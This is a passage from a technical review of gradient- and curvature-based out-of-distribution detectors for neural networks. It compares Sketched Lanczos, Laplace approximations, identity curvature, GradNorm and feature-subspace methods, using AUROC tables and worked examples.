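This method compresses the long vectors before making them perpendicular, which reverses the natural order. Miani and colleagues prove that the order makes little difference if s is large enough. The required s grows only with the logarithm of p, so the method saves more memory on larger networks. For an image model with 3.9 million weights, they stored 100 directions in a million numbers instead of 386 million.

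The compression error is a fraction of the Jacobian's total squared length, not of the residual. This matters for familiar inputs because their residual can be a small difference between two large numbers. If 1% of a gradient's squared length lies outside the subspace and the error is 5% of the total, the error is five times the true score. Miani and colleagues expect the error to scale as √(kt/s), where t is the number of outputs. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used k = 81, t = 10 and s = 10,000, which gives 0.28. Typical errors are probably much smaller, since this rate comes from a guarantee that also covers unfavourable cases. Still, adding directions reduces the true residual of familiar inputs but makes its estimate noisier, so increasing k at a fixed s eventually stops helping.

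Sketching does not reduce computation. Each of the k steps multiplies a vector by G, which takes a pass through the training data, and scoring a new input still requires a backward pass for each output.

### Detection at a fixed memory budget

Miani and colleagues gave each method enough memory for three vectors of p numbers. Ordinary low-rank methods could keep three directions, while Sketched Lanczos kept between 30 and 132. The memory budget covers U_S but not the random signs inside S. It also ignores the 22 vectors that SCOD needs while building a three-direction summary, which favors SCOD. The team repeated most tests with enough memory for ten vectors. The table gives AUROC and includes, for comparison, a diagonal Laplace approximation, which always takes one vector.

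| Familiar data | Novel data | Local ensemble, 3 vectors | Local ensemble, 10 vectors | Sketched Lanczos, 3 vectors | Sketched Lanczos, 10 vectors | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | handwritten digits | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | faces with held-out attributes | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
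| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | clothing | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

In the first three rows, Sketched Lanczos does better with three vectors of memory than a local ensemble does with ten. The extra directions evidently help more than the compression error hurts. The advantage roughly halves in each of these rows as memory grows from three vectors to ten.

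The largest network was a Swin transformer, an image classifier with 197 million weights. Miani and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without ten of the classes and used those classes as novel data. Sketched Lanczos had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight classes they report, with an average of 0.62 against 0.58 for the local ensemble. They left out the other two classes, and five of the 19 ways of corrupting CIFAR-10 images, because no method reached 0.5 on them. These omissions make all the methods look better than they are. The ImageNet results also come from a single trained network.

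The weights mattered much less than the number of directions. With three directions and the Gauss-Newton matrix for both methods, Laplace variance and the local ensemble had the same AUROC to two decimals in every test except those on ImageNet, where they differed by at most 0.03. This agrees with the limit for small α, because the three largest eigenvalues of a trained network are usually far above any reasonable prior precision.

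The number of directions also stops mattering once it is high enough. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with enough memory for 300 vectors. Laplace variance with 300 directions and Sketched Lanczos with 1,000 then scored the same on the three held-out attributes (0.80 for baldness, 0.74 for glasses and 0.64 for moustaches), and local ensembles and SCOD came within 0.01 of them. Diagonal Laplace, which ignores correlations between the network's parameters, reached only 0.54, 0.57 and 0.45. On this network, ignoring those correlations was much more harmful than choosing the wrong weight for each eigenvector.

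### Where a few directions are not enough

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, every low-rank method in the Sketched Lanczos paper scored between 0.53 and 0.54 at both budgets, barely better than chance. *Bayes without Underfitting* reports 0.836 on the same datasets with a similar network, using the algorithm that alternates between batches and stores no eigenvectors. Plain confidence scored 0.816 in that paper.

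The two papers use different protocols. The later one estimates the variance of each logit from 30 sampled weight changes and takes the largest variance, rather than adding up the logits. The number of directions may also matter, because a score that removes too little of the gradient mostly measures the gradient's length. Even 81 directions are few for a dataset that gives 500,000 equations, and in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, ten directions left more than a third of a familiar gradient's squared length outside the subspace.

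Stopping early may also explain some of the alternating algorithm's success. If its network had about 272,000 parameters, like the one in the Sketched Lanczos paper, there were more equations than parameters, and possibly only the directions due to symmetry were completely flat. After a limited number of steps, the algorithm will have removed steep directions almost completely and shallow ones only in part. The directions would then have weights that decrease gradually as curvature increases, like those of the Laplace variance, although the method is meant to give weights of exactly 0 and 1.

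For a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the detector had an AUROC of 0.26 at distinguishing digits from clothing, which means it usually ranked pictures of clothing as more familiar than digits. Diagonal Laplace, the worst method in the other rows of the table, scored 0.94 on the same test.

The first-layer weights suggest an explanation. The network has a single hidden layer, and the derivative of its output with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of the pixel it multiplies. Pixels near the edge are black in almost every picture of a digit, so the training data barely constrain their weights, but clothing often fills those pixels. Diagonal Laplace gives these weights a high variance and gives a low variance to weights that many training images use. Sketched Lanczos removes 45 of the 15,910 directions and gives the rest a weight of 1, so the edge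 pixels have no special influence and the score depends mainly on the gradient's length. Bright pictures may have shorter gradients because they push the hidden units towards their upper and lower limits, where the derivatives are small.

If this is right, the fault lies in treating every direction after the first 45 as equally unconstrained, not in looking for flat directions. *Bayes without Underfitting* gives some support. On a small convolutional network trained on digits, its projection detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.926, while diagonal Laplace averaged 0.772 and varied widely between training runs. A convolutional network reuses its first-layer weights across the whole image, so the images' black edges don't leave any of those weights unconstrained.

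### Other ways to save memory

The alternating algorithm does more computation instead of storing directions. It passes through the training data repeatedly to sample each weight change, but it can store the samples and reuse them for every new input. It also stores a small inverse matrix for each batch. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 images, these inverses take about 80 million numbers, while 81 uncompressed directions for the small network would take 22 million. The algorithm therefore saves memory only when the network is large compared with the dataset. For models with many outputs, a variant uses one loss gradient per training example instead of the full Jacobian, which reduces each inverse to a 16-by-16 matrix. This lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 on the held-out CelebA attributes.

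The random subset of weights that Gupta and colleagues use for diffusion models also saves memory, because it requires only the matching columns of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Miani and colleagues left Kronecker-factored Laplace out of both their comparisons because it needs a separate implementation for each type of layer, and they knew of none for the attention layers in their larger networks. It keeps correlations within a layer with modest memory use, so it would have been the natural method to compare with sketching.

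### Dropping the curvature altogether

Giving every direction the same weight takes no memory and no training data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* argues that this is also roughly correct for large networks. In a large network, almost all the eigenvalues γ_j of G are near zero, so α dominates γ_j + α in almost every direction, and (G + αI)^-1 is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

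Counting directions is misleading here, however, because familiar gradients are not spread evenly over them. Miani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients concentrate along the few steep eigenvectors. With a million unconstrained weights added to the three-weight example, the inverse matches the identity in all but two directions. Yet the familiar gradient (1, 0, 0, …) still has a Laplace variance of 0.0099, whereas the identity gives it a score of 1, the same as for a gradient along any unconstrained weight.

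*An Isotropic Approach* compares both scores with the variance of the prediction over weights drawn from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This sampling does not assume a Gaussian posterior, but it is practical only for small networks. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with this variance.

| Problem | Squared gradient length | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1.00 |
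| Nonlinear regression | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Classification, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classification, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Classification, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Curvature clearly helped in nonlinear regression, where the largest eigenvalue was about 15,000 times the smallest. In linear regression the ratio was only 3.2, so the identity matrix was a good approximation. Curvature added almost nothing on the classification problems, but this is weak evidence that the identity matrix is adequate there. The paper differentiates the predicted probability p, and in a two-class problem that gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero for confident predictions. Because this factor multiplies both scores equally, it can hide the differences between their weights. The paper gives a similar explanation.

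The paper also reports that, on the ring problem, the rank correlation between the squared gradient length and the reference fell from 0.97 with 12 weights to 0.66 with 17,412, then rose to 0.87 with about a million. The rise fits the argument that the identity becomes a better approximation in large networks. But the paper gives no Laplace results for these networks, so using curvature might have improved the match at every size.

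### Identity Curvature Laplace

Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023), in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a detector based on the same simplification. They started from a Laplace approximation to the last layer and replaced the precision matrix G + αI with αI. Every weight then has variance 1/α, and every logit has variance ‖features‖²/α (ignoring the bias).

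They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and compared the result with last-layer Laplace approximations that keep the curvature. The table gives AUROC, with the novel images again divided into near and far. For the "identity" column, they still computed the curvature once to choose α by marginal likelihood. For the "identity, no curvature" column, they skipped that step.

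| Familiar data | Novel data | Gauss-Newton | Empirical Fisher | Kronecker-factored | Identity | Identity, no curvature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.778 |
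| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.901 |

Zhdanov and colleagues count the identity as beating the other Laplace approximations in five of six cases, but one of the five is a tie with the empirical Fisher matrix, and the largest margin over that matrix is 0.006. The differences from the Gauss-Newton matrix are somewhat larger on CIFAR-10, about 0.01. These results show that a last-layer Laplace detector loses little by ignoring curvature, but they are much weaker evidence that using curvature makes detection worse.

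Their explanation is that the Fisher matrix, whose eigenvalues are very unequal, describes the features badly when the classes are well separated. If so, using the identity matrix instead should help most on data with distinct classes.

They tested this by measuring the average cosine between the features of images from different classes, which is low when the classes are well separated. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used two sets of five CIFAR-100 classes. One mixed unrelated classes, such as flowers and insects, and the other contained only kinds of tree. The identity's advantage was larger on CIFAR-10 and the mixed set, where the cosines were lower. When they replaced the mixed classes with trees one at a time, ordinary last-layer Laplace gradually overtook the identity. This is good evidence for a link with separation, although it comes from a few closely related datasets.

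A third experiment added a training penalty on large Fisher eigenvalues, and the gap between the two methods closed as the penalty grew stronger. This would happen whatever the reason for the identity's advantage. If the eigenvalues shrink relative to α, (G + αI)^-1 approaches the identity divided by α, so the two methods must give similar results.

The CIFAR-10 figures are also hard to interpret. With the penalty, a gap of 0.006 remained on both near and far images. This is smaller than the original gap for the Gauss-Newton matrix but larger than the original gap of about 0.004 to 0.005 for the empirical Fisher matrix, and the paper does not make clear which it uses as the baseline. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of the loss, had a much larger effect than the choice of matrix. It raised ordinary last-layer Laplace to 0.919 on near images, above both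 versions of the identity method in the table.

### The amount of variance

A simpler explanation is that dropping the curvature adds variance. For any fixed α, 1/α is larger than 1/(γ_j + α) wherever the curvature γ_j is positive, so using the identity increases the variance of every logit and also changes the relative weight of the directions.

The total amount affects detection. Zhdanov and colleagues found that raising α from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-10 lowered AUROC from 0.903 to 0.888 on near images and from 0.922 to 0.909 on far ones. These changes are larger than the gap between the identity and the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the detector ranked inputs by variance alone, changing α under the identity would multiply every score by the same number and leave AUROC unchanged. The detector must therefore combine the variance with the logits through the predicted class probabilities.

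A common approximation for these probabilities divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before applying the softmax. With identity curvature, v is the same for every class, so the method softens the prediction by an amount that depends only on the length of the feature vector. When v is large, the logits and the divisor both grow in proportion to that length, so it nearly cancels. The method then behaves much like ordinary confidence computed at a higher temperature from feature vectors of equal length.

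The Kronecker-factored results fit this explanation. They match plain confidence to three decimals on all four CIFAR tests, which suggests that this approximation added almost no variance. The empirical Fisher matrix comes closest to the identity. This is expected if the network fits its training data well, because small errors shrink that matrix, so α dominates. A fair test of the directions would scale each covariance matrix to give the same average variance on familiar images. Zhdanov and colleagues chose each method's α by marginal likelihood, which does not guarantee equal average variance.

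### Curvature from only part of the data

*An Isotropic Approach* tests how scores depend on the data used to estimate the curvature. It considers language models whose training data are secret, so the curvature must be estimated from other text. To imitate this, it trains a small network on points arranged in concentric rings, then computes the curvature from only the top or bottom half of the points. With curvature from the top half, the average score in that half was a twentieth of the average in the bottom half, and the ratio was reversed with curvature from the bottom half. Using the identity instead of the curvature gave nearly equal averages in the two halves.

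The same happened with a language model fine-tuned to sort messages from 20 internet newsgroups. With curvature from computing messages alone, the average ratio of a message's score to its score with curvature from all the topics was nearly seven times as high for politics and religion as for computing. The identity matrix gave rankings closer to those from the full curvature (a rank correlation of 0.979) than curvature from any single topic did (0.920 to 0.962), though curvature from a small sample of all the topics came slightly closer still (0.984).

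The paper treats the lower scores near the chosen data as a distortion. They do distort uncertainty estimates for a network trained on all the data, but they are desirable in a novelty detector. The network's weights were the same in every comparison, so the curvature alone made the score low for one kind of input and high for another. An operator could therefore define familiarity relative to a chosen set of examples. The identity matrix does not allow this, because its score depends on the training data only through the trained weights.

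## Whether gradients add to features and confidence

The simplest identity-curvature detector uses only an input's feature vector and logits, which the network already computes to make its prediction. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that gradient detectors for classifiers work by combining the size of the features with the predicted probabilities, which can be done without computing a gradient.

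Their main example is GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm computes the loss gradient for a label spread evenly over all the classes and adds up the absolute values of its entries. A small total marks an input as novel. On an ImageNet classifier, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 71.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison, which used the energy of the logits.

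The best version of GradNorm uses only the weights of the last layer, where the gradient has a simple form. Let h be the feature vector that enters this layer, p the predicted probabilities and C the number of classes. The gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − 1/C) h, so

GradNorm = (Σ_i |h_i|) × (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|).

The first factor measures the features' length, and the second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. The feature factor alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and the output factor alone 0.817, while their product reached 0.863. Huang and colleagues, who derived this product themselves, see the result as evidence that gradients combine two kinds of information. Igoe and colleagues accept the algebra but conclude that the gradient is unnecessary.

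### Scores without gradients

Igoe and colleagues first used classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, testing each on the other two datasets as novel inputs, for six pairs in total. They then repeated the ImageNet test. Besides GradNorm, they tested their own gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's length over labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. In the last layer, ExGrad equals 2 (Σ_i |h_i|) × Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

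The table gives average AUROC. "Feature length" means the sum of the absolute values of h.

| Score | Uses a gradient | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, last layer | yes | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad, last layer | yes | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Distance of p from uniform | no | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Σ p_k(1 − p_k) | no | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Confidence | no | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | no | 0.910 | 0.827 |
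| Feature length × energy | no | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, scores that use only the predicted probabilities did best. On ImageNet, feature length helped, and multiplying it by the energy beat GradNorm on all four sets of novel images. Results on the small datasets vary too much between dataset pairs to rank the scores reliably. GradNorm scored 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers but 0.735 for house numbers against handwritten digits. Still, the gradient-free scores did about as well as the gradient-based ones, which is enough for the sceptical argument.

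Another of their results shows that an above-chance AUROC is weak evidence for a score's rationale. They averaged the gradient itself over labels, weighted by the model's probabilities p_k, and squared the length of the average. That average is zero for every input, because Σ_k p_k × (gradient of log p_k) is the gradient of Σ_k p_k, which always equals 1. The score still had an AUROC of 0.741 in the last layer. It must have been ranking inputs by rounding error, unless the code computed something other than the published formula.

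All of these scores measure the length of a gradient, and none compares a new gradient with the training gradients. The experiments therefore do not directly test projection or Fisher-weighted scores. The sceptical case against those scores depends on extending the algebra to them.

### Projection in the last layer

For any stand-in label y, the last layer's loss gradient is (p − y) h^T. If the columns of S are the main directions of the training features, projecting the gradient onto them gives (p − y)(S S^T h)^T. GradOrth's score is the length of this matrix, which is

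‖p − y‖ × ‖S^T h‖.

The score is therefore the size of the output error times the length of the projected features, and computing it takes only a forward pass. The subspace may contribute little to the score. Behpour and colleagues keep enough directions to retain 97% of the training features' squared length, so a typical familiar input keeps about 98% of its feature length after projection. If half of a novel input's squared feature length lies outside the subspace, its score falls by 29%. With ten classes and an evenly spread label, a drop in confidence from 100% to 60% lowers the score by 44%, even if the features stay the same. A confident prediction gives a novel input the largest possible error factor, which makes the input look familiar.

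GradPCA uses logit gradients, so it has no error factor. Its appendix implies that its default version amounts to PCA on features. If so, working with the features directly would cut the memory for ImageNet from 7.5 GB to about 8 MB. In the tests by Seleznova and colleagues, GradPCA had a mean AUROC of 0.902 across the six benchmarks, compared with 0.873 for an earlier PCA detector for features. If both methods are feature detectors, this difference must come from something other than gradients, such as the use of class means.

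More generally, the feature vector h determines the logits and therefore p, so every last-layer score is a function of h. A last-layer gradient may put the information in h into a useful form, but it contains no information that h lacks.

### The confidence factor in Fisher scores

For a softmax classifier, the last-layer Fisher matrix of a single input is

F_x = (diag p − p p^T) ⊗ h h^T,

where diag p is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. A Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two parts separately over the training data, giving a matrix B for the outputs and a matrix A for the features. A small constant added to each makes them invertible. Since the trace of a Kronecker product is the product of the traces, the Fisher score becomes

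Tr(F_x (B ⊗ A)^-1) = Tr((diag p − p p^T) B^-1) × h^T A^-1 h.

The second factor resembles a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread along each direction, but it is measured from the origin instead of from a class mean. The first factor depends only on the predicted probabilities and shrinks as confidence rises. For two classes, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of one class. That product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

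A novel input can therefore pass as familiar if the network confidently misclassifies it. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, a familiar input with p = 0.9 and a squared feature distance of 1 scores 0.09, while a novel input with p = 0.999 and a squared distance of 20 scores only 0.02.

Moving farther from the training data can even lower the score. Suppose the two logits differ by 3, which gives p = 0.95, and we triple the feature vector. The squared distance grows ninefold, but the logits now differ by 9 (ignoring the bias), and the score falls to about a fortieth of its original value. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become fully confident far from the data, so a Fisher score can fail there, just as plain confidence can.

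The same problem arises when the Fisher matrix covers the whole network and is computed without Kronecker factors. With two classes, an input's Fisher matrix is exactly p(1 − p) d d^T, where d is the difference between the two logits' gradients, so SCOD's score also contains the factor p(1 − p). With more classes, the trace of diag p − p p^T is Σ p_k(1 − p_k), which is at most 2(1 − confidence). A small score correctly indicates that small weight changes would hardly alter such a confident prediction, but the input may still be unfamiliar.

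Igoe and colleagues tested the trace of F_x, the expected squared length of the gradient, as a score. SCOD's formula starts with this trace and then subtracts the familiar directions. On the six small pairs, the trace had an AUROC of 0.919 for the last layer and 0.921 for the whole network, whereas Σ p_k(1 − p_k) alone reached 0.933. Any advantage of a Fisher score over confidence would then have to come from the subtraction, and SCOD's best version only slightly beat output entropy on classification tasks.

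The two factors can also push the score in opposite directions. In ExGrad, the output factor is larger for uncertain predictions, which are more common on novel inputs. But novel images tend to have shorter feature vectors, and on ImageNet, multiplying the output factor by feature length lowered its AUROC from 0.799 to 0.694. A Fisher score has the same weakness if its curvature matrix doesn't correct for length. The term h^T A^-1 h also grows with the square of the feature vector's length.

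### Scores that avoid the factor

Scores built on the raw Jacobian or on logit gradients leave out the matrix diag p − p p^T for the new input. Examples are the variance of a logit under a Laplace approximation, Sketched Lanczos and GradPCA. The energy gradient used by Wu and colleagues does depend on p, but in the last layer its length is ‖p‖ × ‖h‖, apart from any rescaling. With ten classes, ‖p‖ ranges from 0.32 for a uniform prediction to 1 for a fully confident one, so high confidence does not shrink the length towards zero.

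The Laplace variance still depends on H(x) through the training data, because the Gauss-Newton matrix G weights each training input by its own H(x). If the network is almost certain about all its training data, G may be small compared with the prior precision, and the variance then depends almost entirely on gradient length.

Leaving out confidence also discards a signal that often helps. For example, Sketched Lanczos barely beat chance at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, while plain confidence did much better on the same task with a similar network.

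### Earlier layers

Gradients from earlier layers can contain information that is missing from the last layer's features. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is still an outer product, b a^T, where a is the layer's input and b is the error passed back from later layers. But b depends on which units are active in those layers, not just on p. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products over positions. If two positions have the same a, their contributions add up when their errors agree and cancel when the errors are opposite. The length of the gradient therefore does not split into a feature length and an error size. (The error b is still proportional to p − y, so loss gradients shrink in every layer when the prediction matches the stand-in label.)

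So far, experiments with gradient length have found little benefit in using gradients from earlier layers. For GradNorm on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.863 for the last layer, compared with 0.764 for the first block of layers, 0.851 for the fourth and 0.811 for all the weights together. Igoe and colleagues tested six gradient scores, not counting one that should be zero, on both the last layer and the whole network. The whole network did better on three of them, by at most 0.011.

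They also tested the idea that novel inputs have large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to fit them. They added the loss of one training example per class to the new input's loss, so that lowering the total would require a real mapping from images to classes. If the idea were right, the whole network's gradient should have been more informative than the last layer's, but its AUROC was 0.787, against 0.925 for the last layer's.

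This is good evidence against explaining gradient length by feature learning, but weaker evidence against using earlier layers in a projection. Layers with large gradients dominate the length of the whole gradient and can hide useful information in other layers. Adding the gradients of training examples may also obscure the new input's gradient.

Projection methods have benefited more from earlier layers. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, using a block of convolutional layers raised GradPCA's AUROC to 0.980, but this was still lower than the AUROC of nearest neighbours on features. The variant that applies PCA to individual gradients beat nearest neighbours on FPR95 (3.0% against 4.9%). Wu and colleagues, who used all the weights, also found an advantage over features on most of their ImageNet networks.

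Seleznova and colleagues took the features for their nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis baselines from the last hidden layer only. An advantage for gradients from earlier layers might therefore come from the layers rather than the gradients. To separate these explanations, the baselines would need to use activations from the same layers as the gradients.

### Regression networks

Igoe and colleagues studied only classifiers. A regression network that outputs a single number gives no measure of confidence. With squared-error loss, H(x) is constant, so the Fisher score has no confidence factor. SCOD's clearest gains came from tasks of this kind. But regression networks still have features, and SCOD's experiments did not include a detector based on feature distance.

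Madras and colleagues compared local ensembles with nearest neighbours, and on the wine data local ensembles did better even when the distance used the activations of every layer. This is the best evidence that gradients can add something to features. However, it comes from small networks and an artificial kind of novelty, and the advantage was not consistent on their CelebA classifiers.

### Whether gradients are harder to imitate

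Seleznova and colleagues offer another reason to prefer gradients. Earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, showed that an attacker can make a novel input's hidden features resemble those of familiar data. Seleznova and colleagues expect the gradients of familiar data to be harder to imitate because gradients have many more dimensions than features. Their main benchmarks do not test this, because they use ordinary novel images rather than adversarial ones.

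Counting dimensions exaggerates the difficulty of reproducing gradients. In the last layer, an attacker who reproduces the features also reproduces the logit gradients, however many weights there are. Even across the whole network, the gradients of novel inputs are far from random. Wu and colleagues found that a subspace of 200 dimensions out of 11 million contained about a quarter of the squared length of the gradients of house numbers, compared with about 0.002% if those gradients pointed in random directions.

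The argument is stronger for earlier layers, because two inputs with the same final features can have different activations and gradients there. But an attacker only needs to get the detector's score past its threshold, which doesn't require copying an entire gradient. The best test would be to optimise inputs against a gradient detector and a feature detector that use the same layers.

### Feature-subspace detectors

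Detectors that use only features have meanwhile improved. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) introduced ActSub, which applies a singular value decomposition to the last layer's weight matrix to separate feature directions with a large effect on the logits from those with little or none. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 directions do not affect the logits.

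ActSub divides an input's feature vector into these two parts and scores each one. For the low-effect part, it computes the cosine similarity to the most similar images in a sample of the training set. For the high-effect part, it rescales the activations with SCALE, an existing method, and computes the energy. It then raises the first score to a power chosen on validation data and multiplies the result by the second score.

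On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ActSub had an AUROC of 0.967 and an FPR95 of 15.1%, compared with 0.957 and 20.1% for SCALE alone. ActSub's low-effect part was better than its high-effect part at detecting photographs of textures, with an AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.891, but worse at detecting photographs of places, with 0.821 compared with 0.951.

The choice of directions strongly affected detection. On novel images that differ strongly from the training data, the low-effect part alone had an AUROC of 0.927. The AUROC fell to 0.716 when Zöngür and colleagues instead used PCA to find the directions along which the training features vary least. A last-layer residual score uses similar directions, since these are the ones left after PCA removes the main feature directions. The low-effect part also shows how a gradient can add information to confidence without adding any to features. This part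 barely affects the logits, but it appears in the last layer's logit gradients because they contain the whole feature vector.

ActSub's FPR95 of 15.1% is well below the 23.0% that Wu and colleagues report for their best gradient detector, also with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The feature detectors that Wu and colleagues tested were evidently weaker than newer ones. The comparison with ActSub is indirect, because the two results may come from different trained weights and test images, and ActSub's main results include no detector that uses weight gradients. ActSub also requires a linear classification layer, and Zöngür and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, so it is not yet an alternative to gradients for regression.

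## Whether the scores measure epistemic uncertainty

Sharma and colleagues use one score for both novelty and epistemic uncertainty, and they expect predictions far from the training data to be wrong and overconfident. This merges three questions: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the training data fail to determine the prediction, and whether the prediction is wrong.

Novelty, epistemic uncertainty and error can each occur without the other two. In the three-weight model, the input (30, 10, 0) is novel, but if the true relation is linear and the labels are free of noise, all weights that fit the training data predict it correctly. If the labels are noisy, the prediction at the training input (3, 1, 0) is uncertain because a fresh set of labels would shift it, but the input is familiar and the prediction may happen to be right. A straight line fitted to a million points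 on a curve gives wrong predictions for most familiar inputs, although the data determine the line almost exactly.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the best possible scores for detecting novel inputs and for avoiding errors. For novelty detection, the best score is the input's probability density under the novel distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. Neither the labels nor the network's predictions affect this ratio. For avoiding errors, the best score is the expected loss. The regret is the part of that loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Suppose 60% of annotators call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that assigns those same probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.67 but no regret, while one that assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog has a loss of 0.98 and a regret of 0.31.

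Regret also connects errors to open predictions, because the posterior variance of a prediction equals its expected regret under squared error if the Bayesian model's assumptions are correct. The Laplace variance therefore predicts regret, but it cannot predict the straight line's errors, because calculating it requires assuming that some setting of the weights is right.

### From a gradient to an open prediction

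For a model that is linear in its weights, a large residual means that well-fitting models disagree about x. To conclude this for other networks, we must assume that training reached a minimum, that the network is nearly linear over the relevant weight changes, that we can ignore other minima, and that distances in weight space are meaningful.

If the method uses the Hessian, it needs training to have reached a minimum. Otherwise the loss may still slope along a direction of zero curvature, and the Hessian won't show that moving in that direction changes the fit. The unpenalised loss has no slope in any direction perpendicular to all the rows of the training Jacobians, even if training stopped early, because its gradient is a weighted sum of those rows. A residual that excludes every direction the rows span therefore doesn't require a minimum, but one that excludes only the top k can still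 include directions in which the loss slopes.

Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix. One is that the derivatives of the log-likelihood are near zero at the end of training. This must hold for each example separately, so it requires a very good fit. The other is that a ReLU network has no second derivatives, which is wrong if the derivatives are with respect to all the weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its inputs and in the weights of any single layer, but not in all its weights together. For example, differentiating f(x) = w1 w2 x by w1 and then by w2 gives x.

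Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) tested linearity in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They drew weights from a Laplace posterior for a network that classifies handwritten digits. With these weights, the linearised network was 92.6% accurate, while the original network was 14.6% accurate, barely above chance. Most of the weights that the Laplace posterior treats as plausible therefore don't fit the training data. The residual is still correct for very small weight changes, but it may not describe the disagreement among networks with larger weight changes, including those at other minima.

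### Measuring distance in weight space

Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem of distance with a model that has two weights:

f(x) = w1 ReLU(w2 x).

Multiplying w1 by any positive number and dividing w2 by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones.

If all the training inputs are negative, their gradients are zero, so they constrain neither the weights nor the prediction at x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is (w2, w1), and all of it is residual. Its length is 1.41 for the first pair of weights and 10.0 for the second, although the two networks compute the same function.

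Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two points. Suppose we add a second unit with its own input and weights, w3 ReLU(w4 x2), and set all four weights to 1. After training on negative values of both inputs, (1, 0) scores 1.41 and (0, 2) scores 2.83. Changing the first unit's weights to (10, 0.1) raises the score of (1, 0) to 10.0 and leaves the score of (0, 2) at 2.83.

The Laplace variance has the same problem. If the two-weight model trains on the single input x = 1, with α and the noise variance both 1, the Laplace variance at that input is 0.67 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.99 for (10, 0.1).

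Rescaling the weights does not change whether a residual is exactly zero. It multiplies corresponding entries of the training gradients and the new gradient by the same factors, so a new gradient that was a linear combination of training gradients remains one. To first order, checking whether the residual is zero therefore shows whether the data determine a prediction, regardless of the scale of the weights, but the size of a nonzero residual depends on that scale.

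A Bayesian can reply that the prior sets the scale. Among all pairs of positive weights whose product is 1, (1, 1) has the smallest penalty on w1² + w2², so fully penalised training would not end at (10, 0.1). This makes the choice less arbitrary, but only if the prior reflects an actual belief about individual weights.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes a related argument that the marginal likelihood of a Laplace approximation stays the same under a change of coordinates if one transforms every part of its derivation. This answers the objection about measuring a feature in metres or centimetres, but it does not help when two different settings of the weights, in the same coordinates, give the same function.

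### Which Laplace variants are invariant

Roy and colleagues prove that equivalent networks can have different Laplace covariances, because the Gauss-Newton matrix changes along a path of equivalent weights. They also prove a version of the local-ensemble argument that does not linearise the network. It applies to all the networks reachable by a continuous path along which no training prediction changes. Their predictions have zero variance on the training inputs, and positive variance at a new input if at least one of these networks gives a different prediction there.

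The paper's own method, Laplace diffusion, takes many small random steps through weight space and recomputes the Gauss-Newton matrix as it goes. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step. The table compares both with sampled Laplace, which runs the original network with weights drawn from the Gaussian.

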